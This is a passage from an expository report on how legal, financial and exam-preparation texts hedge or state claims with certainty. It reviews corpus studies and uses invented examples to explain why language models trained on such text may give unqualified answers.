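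According to *Analysing hedging in legal discourse using small-scale and large-scale corpora* (2015), also by Vass, the results from a small hand-read sample and a much larger computer count correlated. (The article gives the size of the larger collection as nearly eight million words. That is about the number of characters in 1.27 million words, so it may be the same collection.)

The gap between the genres varies greatly by word. "Perhaps" is three times as common in the articles as in the decisions, and "likely" is about twice as common. "Would" is slightly more common in the decisions. The table gives rates for the three modal verbs that usually express possibility. The rates are calculated from Vass's counts and those in Mazzi's *It must be obvious that this line of argument is utterly inconsistent…* (2015), which covers 46 Irish Supreme Court judgments on agriculture.

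| Per 1,000 words | "May" | "Might" | "Could" | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court decisions | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Irish Supreme Court judgments | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| US law review articles | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 4.9 |

These totals are close to the 4.1 that Piqué-Angordans and Andreu-Besó found in health-science articles. The comparison is fairly safe because all the counts cover the same three words.

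The counts for "may" include the many places where a legal text gives permission. "Might" is a better guide to hedging because it hardly ever has that meaning. It appears about a third as often in each court's opinions as in law review articles. By this measure, court opinions are much less tentative than legal scholarship, although the total for all three verbs makes them look fairly similar.

Vass also found more "if" clauses and more uses of "even if" in the Supreme Court decisions than in the articles. A judge who writes that a non-compete clause is void if the employer gave nothing in return for it tells the reader what the answer depends on without using a hedge. Legal writing may therefore have fewer hedges than legal scholars would like and still give plenty of conditional answers.

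### "Clearly" and "must"

Judges use some boosters more often than academics do. Breeze (2011), in *Disciplinary values in legal discourse*, compared four collections of commercial-law texts, each of about 500,000 words. Adding together her figures for "clear" and "clearly" gives these rates:

| Kind of text | "Clear" and "clearly" per 10,000 words |
|---|---|
| Case law | 6.2 |
| Academic articles | 4.7 |
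| Contracts and other legal documents | 1.0 |
| Legislation | 0.4 |

The rate in general British writing and speech is 4.0. Some of these words aren't boosters; for example, a judge may call a contract clear because it is easy to understand. Even so, the very low rate in legislation makes sense, because a legislature doesn't need words like "clearly" to persuade anyone that its rule is correct.

In the Irish judgments, Mazzi found "clearly" 129 times and "perhaps" only 25 times. He also examined 50 judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union, where the most common item on his list was "must", at 3.1 per 1,000 words compared with 1.2 in the Irish judgments. Much of this comes from fixed phrases such as "must be interpreted as meaning that", which appears 90 times, usually where the court explains what a law means. Most of the English texts are translations, and the phrase is a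 standard way to announce a ruling, so the high rate of "must" doesn't show that EU judges feel more certain than Irish ones.

Researchers have recently begun to compare more legal genres at once. Cheng, Liu and Li (2026), in *Continuum of stance in law*, studied legislation, judgments and academic articles together, and classified their wording as certain or uncertain, direct or indirect, and explicit or implicit. These distinctions are useful because a ruling can be certain without an explicit booster.

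### Majority and dissenting opinions

Dissenting judges have reasons both to hedge and to avoid hedging. They are criticising colleagues they will have to keep working with, but they also want to convince readers that the court was wrong.

Mikutavičius (2021), in *Hedging in the Majority and Dissenting Opinions*, compared ten majority opinions and ten dissents from the US Supreme Court with the same number of each from the European Court of Human Rights, all from 2019 and 2020. He searched for 40 verbs that can act as hedges and had to read each match in context. For example, only 30 of the 1,394 uses of "see" were hedges, because judges so often write "see" before a citation.

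His figures add up to 4.5 hedging verbs per 1,000 words in the American majority opinions and 3.5 in the dissents. In the European court, the dissents have more, with 5.3 compared with 4.2. But his count includes many verbs that report someone else's claim, as in "the plaintiffs argue". It also includes "conclude" and "consider", which judges often use to announce a firm decision, as in "We conclude that Congress broke the law".

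| Hedging verbs per 1,000 words | US majority | US dissents | European majority | European dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All verbs counted | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Without verbs reporting someone else's claim | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Also without "conclude" and "consider" | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

When both groups of verbs are excluded, the American difference disappears but the European one remains. This adjustment is rough, since "consider" sometimes does express doubt, but it shows that the American result depended on what Mikutavičius counted as a hedge. In one dissent in his sample, the writer reports what the majority "suggests" about Congress and then adds, "This is fantasy." "Suggests" counts as a hedge there, although the writer obviously has no doubts.

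In *Lexical verb hedging in legal discourse* (2017), Vass also compared majority and dissenting opinions from the US Supreme Court, along with law journal articles, and linked each genre's use of hedging verbs to its purpose. Mikutavičius reports that she found more hedged language in the dissents, the opposite of his own unadjusted result. Ten opinions of each kind are too few to settle which kind hedges more, especially when judges' styles differ so much.

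Dissents can also be assertive. In *Dissenting with Conviction and Deference*, Daniel (2025) counted 1,009 boosters and 495 hedges in 62 dissents from the Nigerian Supreme Court, or about 3.3 and 1.6 per 1,000 words. These totals exclude modal verbs, but adding her preliminary counts of "must" (512) and "may" (292) would keep the ratio at about two to one.

Many of the hedges Daniel counted are polite phrases. One judge wrote, "The lower court, in my humble view, was clearly in error". The phrase "in my humble view" is a courtesy to colleagues and doesn't weaken the criticism. Daniel also cites Jamie McKeown's research on US Supreme Court opinions, which found that dissents contained more expressions of belief and disbelief than majority opinions did, often in strong terms. McKeown (2022) examined about 274,000 words of the court's opinions on abortion.

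A dissent shows that a question was open even if its author never hedges. The majority and the dissent each give a confident answer with reasons, so someone who reads only the majority opinion may not realise that several judges would have decided the case the other way. A model trained on both opinions could learn both answers, but it would have to connect them to recognise that the question was open, because neither the majority nor the dissenting judges are likely to write that both answers are plausible.

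### Hedging and certainty as tactics

Judges may also choose their words to influence other courts. In *A Positive Theory and Empirical Analysis of Strategic Word Choice*, Hinkle, Martin and colleagues (2012) studied opinions by US federal trial judges from 1998 to 2001 on criminal procedure, discrimination and the environment. They expected judges to hedge more when the appeals court above them had different political views, because a vaguer statement is harder to overturn. They found that some types of language became more common as the political distance grew.

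If this explanation is right, some hedges in these opinions reflect the risk of reversal much more than the strength of the evidence. Two judges who are equally confident in a ruling might hedge it differently because different people will review it.

Corley and Wedeking studied whether confident wording in Supreme Court opinions makes lower courts more likely to follow them. They took a random sample of 110 cases from the 1976 to 1986 terms and used a program to count how often 83 words associated with certainty appeared, including "clearly", "never", "always" and "must". These made up 1.25% of an opinion's words on average, ranging from 0.61% in the least certain opinion to 2.34% in the most certain.

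They then examined 2,772 later decisions by federal appeals courts that interpreted those opinions. A legal citation service had classified each decision by whether the court followed the earlier ruling, only explained it, or criticised or limited it. They controlled for other possible influences, such as the age of the ruling, whether the justices were unanimous and how far apart the two courts were politically.

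With the other factors held constant, the estimated chance that an appeals court would follow a ruling rose from 57% for the least certain opinion to 72% for the most certain. A more typical increase in certainty, of one standard deviation or about one extra certainty word per page, raised the chance from 63.4% to 66.2%.

This doesn't prove that the wording caused the difference. Justices probably write more firmly when the law is clear, and lower courts probably follow clear law more readily whatever words the justices choose. The researchers controlled for the opinion's length and average sentence length, but neither measures the quality of its legal argument. The program also counted each use of "every" and "must", whether or not the word strengthened a claim, and it didn't subtract hedges.

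Still, the result gives some support to the handbooks' advice. Judges who want others to follow their decisions have an incentive to sound certain, even in a close case. Corley and Wedeking warn that the tactic would lose its value if judges always used it. If a language model learned from these opinions when to write "clearly", it would partly be learning when judges were trying to persuade.

### How lawyers grade their advice

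Lawyers who advise clients often have to express how confident they are, and they have a fairly standard vocabulary for it. *Somewhat Qualified, Part 2*, a guide on a University of Texas website, draws on a survey of legal-writing textbooks. The word they recommend most often for a doubtful conclusion is "likely", followed by "probably". In a predictive memorandum, "likely" belongs to a scale that runs from a definite yes to a definite no:

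- The claim will succeed.
- The claim is highly likely to succeed.
- The claim is likely to succeed.
- The claim is unlikely to succeed.
- The claim is highly unlikely to succeed.
- The claim will not succeed.

According to the guide, clients and decision-makers understand "likely" to mean better than even but not certain. That covers 51% to perhaps 90%, so the guide advises writers to explain immediately why they have hedged. The explanation often helps the client more than the hedge. A client who reads "You will likely win unless the other side finds the signed contract" learns what to look for as well as the rough probability of winning.

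The guide's first advice, however, is to avoid hedging when possible. It mentions a law teacher who forbids first-year students to hedge their conclusions because he believes the ban makes them research more carefully and write more clearly. Some lawyers therefore learn to begin with a plain answer, even in the genre where hedging is most useful.

Barristers, the specialist advocates of England and some other countries, also write opinions for clients on the strength of a case. Mikutavičius cites a study by Christoph Hafner, who found that their hedging reflected how confident they were in a position. Members of the public need a hedge to tell them how much to rely on an answer, and the hedging in these opinions comes closer to that than any other in legal writing.

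US tax lawyers use a more precise scale when they give formal opinions on how the tax authorities or a court should treat a transaction. Of the three main levels below, only "more likely than not" has a figure that comes from official regulations. The other two figures are conventions, and lawyers disagree about the exact numbers.

| Wording in the opinion | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| The merger "will" be tax-free. | At least 90% to 95% likely |
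| The merger "should" be tax-free. | At least 70% to 75% likely |
| It is "more likely than not" that the merger will be tax-free. | More than 50% likely |

The level of confidence a lawyer states in a tax opinion matters because a taxpayer who loses may owe a penalty as well as the tax, and a sufficiently strong opinion can help avoid the penalty. Weaker levels cover positions with less than an even chance of success.

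A reader who doesn't know the code could easily take "the merger should be tax-free" to mean that the writer thinks the law ought to exempt it. To a tax lawyer, it means that the merger is probably exempt, but there is a real risk that it isn't. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's word list contains "likely" but not "should", so it would find a hedge only in the last of the three sentences. As with "we suggest" in a medical guideline, a person or model paraphrasing the "should" sentence can accidentally remove the doubt.

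### One question in three genres

The Texas guide illustrates its advice with an imaginary lawyer, Heather Green, an associate at a law firm who wants to sue the firm for retaliation. The question is whether her case can survive a motion to dismiss, a request to end a lawsuit early. In the example, employees who aren't lawyers can sue for retaliation, because this encourages them to report illegal activity. In-house lawyers can't, because their professional duties already require them to report it.

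Green is a lawyer, but she didn't act as the firm's own lawyer, so it isn't clear that either rule covers her. The memorandum below shortens the guide's answer. The textbook and the judgment are invented.

| Genre | Answer |
|---|---|
| Textbook | An employee may sue for retaliation, but an in-house lawyer may not. |
| Memorandum | Green's suit will likely survive, because she did not represent the firm as its lawyer. |
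| Judgment | Green did not represent the firm as its lawyer. The court denies the motion to dismiss. |

The textbook sentence contains "may" twice, but neither is a hedge, because the sentence is about who has a right to sue. The answer is conditional because it depends on the person's job. It is correct, but Green can't tell from it whether she has that right.

The memorandum is the only one of the three that expresses doubt, because it has to predict how a judge will treat a situation that the existing rules don't quite cover. It identifies the most important fact, which is that Green did not advise the firm on its own legal affairs. The prediction might be different if Green had.

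In the judgment, the judge gives the same reason but leaves out "likely". The judge had the power and the duty to settle the question, but may have had no better evidence than the lawyer and found it no easier. If a higher court later agrees, the next edition of the textbook can state that associates at law firms may sue, and students who read it will have no reason to suspect that the answer was ever uncertain. The memorandum that includes "likely" stays in a file at the office of Green's lawyer.

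### Why the public sees so little cautious advice

Lawyers have a duty to keep their clients' affairs confidential. Clients can usually publish the advice they receive, but they seldom have a reason to, and they may lose the right to keep it out of court if they show it to outsiders. An opponent could then use, for example, the lawyer's view that the client's claim is "unlikely to succeed".

Courts and legislatures, by contrast, publish their decisions and rules because people have to follow them. Most of these texts therefore state what the law is or who won. American law students learn from casebooks, which reprint extracts from court opinions and so repeat much of the judges' wording.

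Some legal advice becomes public. The US Department of Justice publishes some of the opinions its lawyers write for the rest of the government, and companies must file certain tax opinions with the securities regulator. Law firms post newsletters about new rulings, but these can't be tailored to an individual reader's facts. Legal-writing textbooks contain sample memoranda, usually about imaginary clients. Bar-exam questions and online advice forums are also public, though they differ from a lawyer's confidential advice in other ways.

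The gap is more misleading in cases that reach the higher courts. Parties often settle when they agree on who would win, so appeal judges disproportionately decide disputes in which both sides thought they had a chance. Lawyers may have written pages of cautious predictions about these cases before the ruling. The public record preserves the ruling, the arguments for it and any dissent, but hardly any of the predictions.

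People who ask a model a legal question usually want to know what a court would probably do in a case that hasn't been decided. A lawyer's memorandum is the best guide to wording such an answer, but training data contains far more judgments and statements of rules than memoranda.

This evidence fits the imitation account better than the medical evidence does, because definite answers are normal in a large body of professional legal writing. But it explains only part of the behaviour. Judgments name the court and set out the facts the decision depends on, and textbooks distinguish between kinds of case. If Green asked a model whether she could sue and it replied "Yes, you can sue", it would be copying the confidence of a judgment without the conditions a judge would include.

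## How much do financial texts hedge?

Financial writers hedge a lot, but often for legal reasons. A typical annual filing by an American company contains the word "may" about a hundred times, partly because the law protects companies that include warnings with their forecasts. Stock analysts hedge more than a third of their sentences, and their hedges are a better guide to real doubt than those in company filings. Chief executives use about twice as many boosters as hedges when they write to shareholders about the future.

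### Word lists for company filings

Public companies in the United States must file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets. The 10-K covers the company's business, accounts and risks. Researchers who study the wording of these filings often use word lists that two finance professors, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald, created for this purpose.

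Earlier researchers had borrowed general-purpose word lists, which worked badly on financial texts. In *When is a Liability not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2009) examined a large sample of 10-Ks from 1994 to 2008. Almost three-quarters of the words that the Harvard dictionary marked as negative in these filings weren't usually negative in finance. "Liability", for example, is an ordinary accounting term. They wrote a new negative list and five other lists, three of which concern certainty.

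| List | Examples | Problem for counting hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | "approximate", "contingent", "risk" | Many of the words name a subject. "We face currency risk" is a plain statement. |
| Weak modal | "may", "could", "might", "possible" | Most are hedges, but "may" can also give permission. |
| Strong modal | "will", "must", "always" | "Will" usually makes a plain forecast, not a boosted one. |

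The weak modal list comes closest to what linguists mean by hedges. The uncertainty list partly measures what a company writes about. For example, an oil producer that says its revenue "fluctuates" with the oil price is using an uncertainty word to state a fact.

The University of Notre Dame's *10X Summaries* dataset gives the total number of words in each filing and the number from each word list, so researchers can calculate a rate without opening a 10-K. This saves work, but it also lets them skip checking how a company used the words.

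In *Between the Hedges*, Cassidy (2015) searched 106 filings for a longer list of hedges. "May" appeared 11,503 times and "could" 8,750 times, or about 109 and 83 times per filing. (Her own averages are somewhat higher, at 124 and 93.) The two words made up almost a third of all the hedges she counted. "Approximately" came third, usually before a sum of money.

Cassidy also tried to separate hedged sentences from sentences that merely contain a word on the list. When Visa writes that it will "renegotiate some portions of our contracts", "some" is on the list but Visa isn't expressing doubt. She used a program that maps the grammar of each sentence, and she called a sentence speculative only if other words depended on the hedge. Of 68,630 sentences with a hedging word, 11,315 passed, or about one in six. (The first figure exceeds the total number of hedges in her tables, so one of the two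 must be wrong.)

This test is too strict because it excludes most uses of the two most common hedges in the filings. In that kind of grammatical map, "may" depends on the main verb and nothing depends on "may", so "Sales may fall" would fail the test. The true share of hedged sentences must therefore be well above one in six.

### Why companies have a legal reason to hedge

A company whose share price collapses after an optimistic forecast can expect investors to sue. In 1995 Congress gave companies a defence, known as the safe harbour for forward-looking statements. Under the U.S. Code, the company isn't liable for a forecast if any one of these conditions holds:

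- The company identified the forecast as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the results differ.
- The forecast was immaterial, meaning too unimportant to matter to investors.
- The investors can't prove that the person who made the forecast, or the executive who approved it, knew it was false or misleading.

The first defence is attractive because a company can prepare it in advance. It covers forecasts of revenue and profit, plans for the business, and the assumptions behind them. It doesn't cover the formal accounts or a company's first sale of shares to the public. It also applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still take action.

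Many companies tell readers that words such as "believe", "expect" and "may" mark forward-looking statements. An employee drafting a filing then has a reason to write "We expect to open the new factory in June" even if the opening is certain. Similarly, a lawyer who adds the warning "A fire could damage our factory" probably hasn't learned of any new fire risk, and the company may well print the same sentence next year.

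The statute calls for companies to name factors that could change their results, which is more useful than a hedge. A company that writes "Our sales depend on keeping our largest customer", for example, has given a conditional answer. But the warnings become less useful as the list grows, because a reader who finds forty risks, each introduced by "could", can't tell which ones the managers worry about.

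### Does the cautious wording carry information?

Some evidence suggests that the hedges in filings reflect real uncertainty about a company's prospects, as well as a wish for legal protection. Kim (2018), in *The Effect of Uncertain and Weak Modal Words in 10-K Filings*, found more uncertain and weak modal words in the filings of companies with volatile businesses, and fewer in those of older companies and companies with more lines of business. One would expect this pattern if companies hedged more when their prospects were less certain. Larger companies also used more of these words, which fits the legal explanation better, since a large company is a more attractive target for a lawsuit.

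After controlling for readability and tone, Kim also found that analysts forecast these companies' earnings more accurately and disagreed less when the filings contained more uncertain and weak modal words. Perhaps the warnings help analysts see where the risks are, or perhaps companies with cautious lawyers disclose more of everything and the extra disclosure helps. Because the result concerns whole filings, it can't show whether any particular "may" expresses doubt.

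Cookson, Moon and Noh (2020), in *Imprecise and Informative*, studied how share prices moved after imprecise filings. They built a list of imprecise words and phrases from 433 Wikipedia sentences with a "weasel" tag, which editors can attach to vague claims such as "Many consider this album to be the quintessential Tic Tok sound". They then counted these words and phrases in 10-Ks from 1997 to 2015. Companies whose filings were more imprecise had unusually high share returns over the next ten weeks, and the gains didn't reverse afterwards. Insiders at these companies also bought more shares.

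They attribute managers' vague writing to promising projects that are still too immature to describe exactly, such as a drug in clinical trials. If they are right, the vagueness is honest and indicates good but uncertain prospects. A reader who took it as a warning would have missed a gain.

This is weaker evidence about hedges than about vagueness. The most common words on the list include "other", "various" and "number of", which rarely lower a writer's commitment to a claim, and the list overlaps very little with Loughran and McDonald's. The phrase "forward-looking statement" also tended to appear near the imprecise words, so the measure probably picked up some legal language.

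The safe harbour can explain why 10-Ks in general contain so many hedges, and differences in hedging between companies can still reveal something about their businesses. Those differences are hard to learn from single sentences because companies use "could" both for a remote risk of fire and for the likely loss of a customer.

### Analysts' reports

Stock analysts write reports advising investors whether to buy a company's shares. These reports combine prose with numbers, including a forecast of earnings per share and often a target price. Xiao and Zang (2025), in *Vague Knowledge*, analysed reports on large American companies from 1995 to 2012 and found a hedging word in 38% of the sentences in an average report.

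The study removed the brokers' standard disclosures before counting hedges, so legal small print doesn't explain the 38% figure. The figure is partly due to a broad word list, which included "some", "many" and "often" as well as "may" and "probably". It therefore can't be compared with the 19% for biology papers in BioScope.

Xiao and Zang wanted to know whether the prose contained information that the numbers left out. They had a language model classify each sentence as positive, negative or neutral, and calculated the tone of each report:

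tone = (positive sentences − negative sentences) ÷ all sentences

Companies tended to earn more than an analyst had forecast when that analyst's prose was more optimistic, and less when it was gloomier. The effect was small. A rise of one standard deviation in the optimism of the tone went with a fall of 6% of a standard deviation in the forecast error, measured as forecast minus actual earnings. The effect was two to nearly three times as strong in reports with vaguer wording. The tone also predicted how analysts would later revise their numbers.

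This suggests that analysts often know something they can't yet put a figure on, so they describe it in hedged prose and wait for more evidence. A check on the word list supports this reading. Xiao and Zang found 6,762 sentences in which analysts described their information as "vague", "unquantifiable" or something similar, and 65% of these contained a hedging word, compared with the average of 38%. Analysts therefore hedge more often when they admit to knowing less. Nobody has shown this as directly for 10-Ks.

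One analyst wrote that Pfizer "may not even be able to achieve $2.00 in 2012" in earnings per share because revenue "will" fall well short of management's target. The analyst hedges the conclusion but not the reason for it. Xiao and Zang point out that deleting "may" would overstate what the analyst knew.

Analysts also rate shares as a buy, a hold or a sell. They can hedge a third of the sentences in a report and still give a single recommendation at the top.

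### Letters from chief executives

Companies also send shareholders a glossier annual report, which usually opens with a letter from the chief executive. In *Boosting Future Prospects or Softening Promises of Success?*, Heiniluoma (2008) studied 23 of these letters from 11 American companies, including General Motors, IBM and Kmart. She marked hedges and boosters by hand in the passages about the future, and compared good years for the share price with bad ones.

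| Per 1,000 words about the future | Good years | Bad years |
|---|---|---|
| Boosters | 64.2 | 65.0 |
| Hedges | 37.8 | 28.5 |

(The table leaves out modal verbs, because her count of those combines "may" with "will" and "must".)

On average, executives used fewer hedges after a bad year than after a good one, and just as many boosters, presumably because worried shareholders needed more reassurance. Companies differed widely, however. Heiniluoma did all the marking herself and counted phrases such as "rock-solid" as boosters. A stricter count would give lower rates and perhaps a different ratio.

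Procter & Gamble's letter for 1999 had the most boosters, at 147 per 1,000 words. The chief executive wrote of the company's future vitality, "Of this, I am very sure." Heiniluoma classed 2000 as one of the company's bad years.

A company can publish a letter like this within weeks of a 10-K full of "could". The safe harbour makes this easier because the forecast itself doesn't need a hedge. The chief executive can write "We will grow faster" as long as the company identifies the sentence as a forecast and includes adequate warnings with it.

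### Economics articles

Economists hedge more than medical researchers in the most direct comparison of the two. Varttala (2001), in *Hedging in Scientifically Oriented Discourse*, marked hedges in 30 American research articles from the 1990s, ten each from economics, medicine and technology. He also marked them in 30 articles from the magazine *Scientific American*, written by specialists for educated readers outside their field.

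| Hedges per 1,000 words | Economics | Medicine | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research articles | 30.7 | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| *Scientific American* | 28.1 | 38.5 | 30.9 |

Varttala counted more kinds of hedge than Hyland did, so his rates are higher throughout. The economics result surprised him, because earlier writers had described economists as arguing forcefully.

Some hedging in economics is mere habit. One article in the sample, based on a survey of chief executives, directors, presidents and vice presidents, states that it "would seem a reasonable assumption" that such people strongly influence company policy. Varttala doubts that any economist would dispute this.

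The magazine's popular articles had more hedges than the research articles in medicine and technology, but slightly fewer in economics. The increases contradict the common view that writers drop their hedges when they address the public. Each total includes a miscellaneous category that was much larger in the magazine. Without that category, the economics rate is clearly lower in the magazine (20.7, compared with 28.2 in journals), while the medical rate is still higher (26.4, compared with 16.7).

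With only ten articles in each group, a few unusual authors could have shifted these averages. *Scientific American* explains research, which is a different task from advising people about their savings.

### Textbooks and money guides

Finance textbooks probably hedge little, for the same reason as medical ones, though this is an inference from the genre and a count could prove it wrong. Much of what finance textbooks teach is also true by arithmetic. For example, "When interest rates rise, the prices of existing bonds fall" needs no hedge if the bonds pay a fixed amount.

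Other textbook statements are true only within a model. A standard formula, the capital asset pricing model, estimates the return on a share like this:

expected return = risk-free rate + β × (market return − risk-free rate)

Here β measures how strongly the share moves with the market. If government bonds pay 3%, the market is expected to return 8% and β is 1.2, the expected return is 3% + 1.2 × (8% − 3%), or 9%. A textbook author can write "The expected return is 9%" without a hedge, since the model's assumptions appear a few pages earlier. "Expected" is a technical term for the average over all possible outcomes, not a hedge, and the actual return could easily be −20%. A reader who sees only the quoted sentence might take it as a forecast.

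Popular money guides probably hedge even less, though this too is inferred from the genre and not from a count. They contain rules that a busy reader can remember, such as "Pay off your credit cards first". That rule is good advice for most people, and a list of exceptions would make it harder to follow.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, bars them from making promissory claims to the public. A broker can't advertise that a fund "will double your money", for example. The rule keeps some confident promises out of investment marketing, but it doesn't make brokers hedge, because they can leave out the forecast and advertise low fees instead. It also doesn't apply to someone who writes a money guide and has no connection with a brokerage firm.

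### A battery maker's shares

Suppose an investor is wondering whether to buy shares in Calder, an imaginary battery maker with growing sales. Three writers might discuss the decision as follows.

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Company filing | We expect sales to grow next year. Sales could fall if lithium prices rise or our largest customer leaves. |
| Analyst's report | We believe sales could grow by around 12% next year. Rating: Buy. |
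| Popular guide | Buy companies with growing sales, and hold on to them. |

The filing has two hedges and names two things the outcome depends on, but Calder doesn't advise anyone to buy. The analyst's report has three hedges, counting "around", but its advice is still a single word. The guide has no hedges and doesn't mention Calder. A reader who applies its rule to Calder will conclude "Buy Calder" without learning about the lithium or the customer.

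None of the three writers considers the buyer's circumstances. Someone who needs the money for a house deposit next spring shouldn't put it all into one company, however fast its sales are growing, but someone investing for thirty years with plenty of other savings could reasonably take the risk. A financial adviser would ask about these circumstances first, but advisers, like lawyers, mostly give advice in private. Exam questions for advisers and posts on personal-finance forums often describe the investor, although the answers have their own patterns of hedging.

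The conditions in public financial writing therefore mostly concern companies and markets. A model could copy all of them without learning to ask when the user needs the money.

### Disclaimers and hedges

A hedge applies to a particular claim, whereas a disclaimer covers a whole document, whatever claims it contains. Here is an invented newsletter with a disclaimer at the end:

> The US government will repay these bonds in March. Calder's share price will double by March. Nothing in this newsletter is a guarantee of future results.

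The disclaimer applies equally to both forecasts, although the first is almost certain and the second is a wild guess. If the author had written that the share price "might double", readers would know which forecast to distrust. A cautious sentence is a disclaimer if it would work just as well in another newsletter.

Warnings in company filings can be specific or generic. "Sales could fall if our largest customer leaves" qualifies a particular forecast and gives a reason it might fail. "Actual results may differ materially" would fit any company's forecast. Each sentence contains one weak modal word, so a count of such words scores them the same.

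Stock phrases can mislead researchers in other ways. Cassidy found that when "assurance" governed emotionally loaded words, 88% of them were positive, and she took this as a sign of optimism about the future. But companies typically use the word in the phrase "there can be no assurance that", as Agilent does in one of her examples. Many of those positive words probably describe successes that companies are warning may never happen.

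A good deal of financial writing makes a flat claim and puts the caution somewhere else. The wording of disclaimers hardly changes from one document to the next, so a model can learn to repeat them without learning anything about doubt. A response in the same style, such as "Put your savings in an index fund. This is not financial advice", still gives only one answer.

Disclaimers are also easy to separate from the claims they cover. A reader may quote a forecast without its disclaimer, or a web filter may remove the disclaimer from the bottom of a page before a model trains on the text. The newsletter's forecast about Calder would then appear without a hedge, whereas the wording "might double" would have kept the hedge within the forecast itself.

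## What kind of answer do exam-preparation questions model?

Questions in multiple-choice exams for doctors, lawyers and financial analysts describe a case and have one accepted answer. The examiners' rules exclude hedges and caveats from that answer, so it resembles a model's unhedged replies more closely than textbooks, judgments or company filings do. But exam questions make up a tiny part of the web. They also include the facts that justify the answer, and people who consult a model often leave such facts out.

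### One best answer

The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which helps produce the US medical licensing exam, uses one format for all its questions. Each begins with a description of a patient, followed by a question such as "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?" and a list of options. The wrong options don't have to be completely wrong. *NBME Item-Writing Guide* (Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a man whose limbs have grown weaker over four days, following a respiratory infection. The correct answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, but experts would call the other four diagnoses "somewhat likely". The experts have to agree only on which diagnosis is most likely.

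The format therefore allows for doubt, but the rules on wording keep it out of the options.

| Wording that writers should avoid in the options | Reason |
|---|---|
| "May", "could be" | A cautious claim is more likely to be true, so it hints at the answer. |
| "Usually", "often" | Readers disagree about how often that is. |
| "Always", "never" | Absolute claims are seldom true, so shrewd students rule them out. |
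| Caveats in the correct answer | They make it longer than the others, so it stands out. |

These rules exclude both hedges and boosters, which leaves plain statements. They are meant to make testing fair and are unrelated to the strength of the medical evidence.

The rules also require a question to include enough facts to single out one option. Billings and colleagues discuss a flawed question about which conditions accompany a hole between the lower chambers of a child's heart. Experts have to assume the child's age, the severity of the defect and whether the child has had treatment, and different assumptions lead to different answers. Adding these facts would fix the question. Billings and colleagues also want the patients in exam questions to tell the truth, and they warn writers against copying real cases too closely because "real patients are complicated".

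Examiners check for ambiguity again after students take the test. In one of the guide's examples, 43% of students chose option B and 31% chose the official answer, D. The best students also preferred B. Billings and colleagues conclude that the question probably has two correct answers, and advise against scoring it until an expert reviews it. Cases on which well-informed people disagree therefore tend to drop out of the exam.

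### Where the doubt goes

Here is an invented question in the NBME format, with the kind of short explanation that a revision website might add:

> A 19-year-old student has had a fever, a sore throat and severe tiredness for ten days. She has swollen tonsils, swollen glands at the back of her neck and an enlarged spleen. A blood test shows many atypical lymphocytes (a kind of white blood cell). Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?
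>
> - A. Acute HIV infection
> - B. Cytomegalovirus infection
> - C. Epstein–Barr virus infection
> - D. Streptococcal throat infection
> - E. Toxoplasmosis
>
> **Answer:** C
>
> **Explanation:** This patient has glandular fever, which the Epstein–Barr virus causes. A streptococcal infection also causes a sore throat, but it does not enlarge the spleen.

The only expression of uncertainty is in the question, which asks for the "most likely" cause. The answer, "C", needs no hedge because doctors would agree that the Epstein–Barr virus is the most likely of the five causes. But the answer doesn't indicate how likely that cause is. If the five options covered every possibility, the probability of the most likely one could be 99% or barely more than 20%, and the correct answer would still be "C".

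The explanation goes beyond ranking the options and states a diagnosis, "This patient has glandular fever." It also compares C only with the alternative that is easiest to dismiss. Early HIV infection, cytomegalovirus and toxoplasmosis can all cause a similar illness with atypical lymphocytes, so a doctor would normally order an antibody test and might add an HIV test. A student can get full marks without thinking of either test, but a patient who received the same answer might never be tested for HIV.

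### Bar questions

American states test future lawyers with the Multistate Bar Examination, a 200-question multiple-choice test from the National Conference of Bar Examiners. Timothy Davis, a law professor who chaired the exam's contracts committee, describes the drafting rules in *How Are Questions Written for NCBE's Exams?* (The Bar Examiner, 2019). The correct option must be "unequivocal", and the question should contain only the facts needed to support it and to make the wrong options plausible. Drafters cite a rule or case for each answer, and an editor checks that no other option is defensible. According to *MBE Test Development* (Hill, 2015), committees rewrite or discard questions about law that is too nuanced for a new lawyer.

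The exam also removes the most common condition on a legal answer, which is that it depends on the jurisdiction. According to Jacksonville University's *MBE Resources*, candidates apply generally accepted legal principles unless a question states otherwise.

An invented example:

> A homeowner emailed a painter, "I will pay you $4,000 if you paint my house by June 1." The painter didn't reply but started work the next day. When he had finished two walls, the homeowner emailed that she had changed her mind. If the painter sues for breach of contract, is he likely to prevail?

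The correct option might be "Yes, because he began the work before she withdrew the offer." The question contains "likely", but the answer is a plain "yes". In a real dispute, the homeowner might claim she had already cancelled by phone, or that the two walls looked terrible. The exam candidate can ignore these possibilities because they aren't in the question.

Two of the seven sample questions that Hill prints ask whether someone is "likely to prevail", and both correct answers begin with a plain "yes" or "no". Another has a conditional answer. A brother and sister own land together, the sister mortgages her share, and the brother dies, leaving everything to a cousin. The question is who owns the land, and the correct option begins, "The answer depends on". In some states a mortgage only gives the lender a claim on the property, while in others it transfers title, which would end the sister's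 right to automatically inherit her brother's share. A multiple-choice exam can therefore reward a conditional answer if the examiner includes one among the options.

### Finance questions

The CFA Institute, which runs the main professional exams for investment analysts, excludes some of the most cautious answers from its Level I exam. According to its *CFA Program Level I exam*, questions may contain "most likely" or "least likely", but the options never include "cannot determine" or "not enough information to determine".

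The CFA Institute also publishes questions with explanations, and some of the explanations omit the question's hedge, as in the invented medical example. One question in its *CFA Program Level I Sample Questions* asks when credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with the government, are "most likely to narrow". The explanation states without qualification that they narrow during economic expansions and widen during contractions.

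Other explanations in the same set express some uncertainty, even though the answer key can't. One states that convertible preference shares "tend to" have steadier prices than ordinary shares, and another that a court "may" rule in a client's favour.

### Do the explanations hedge?

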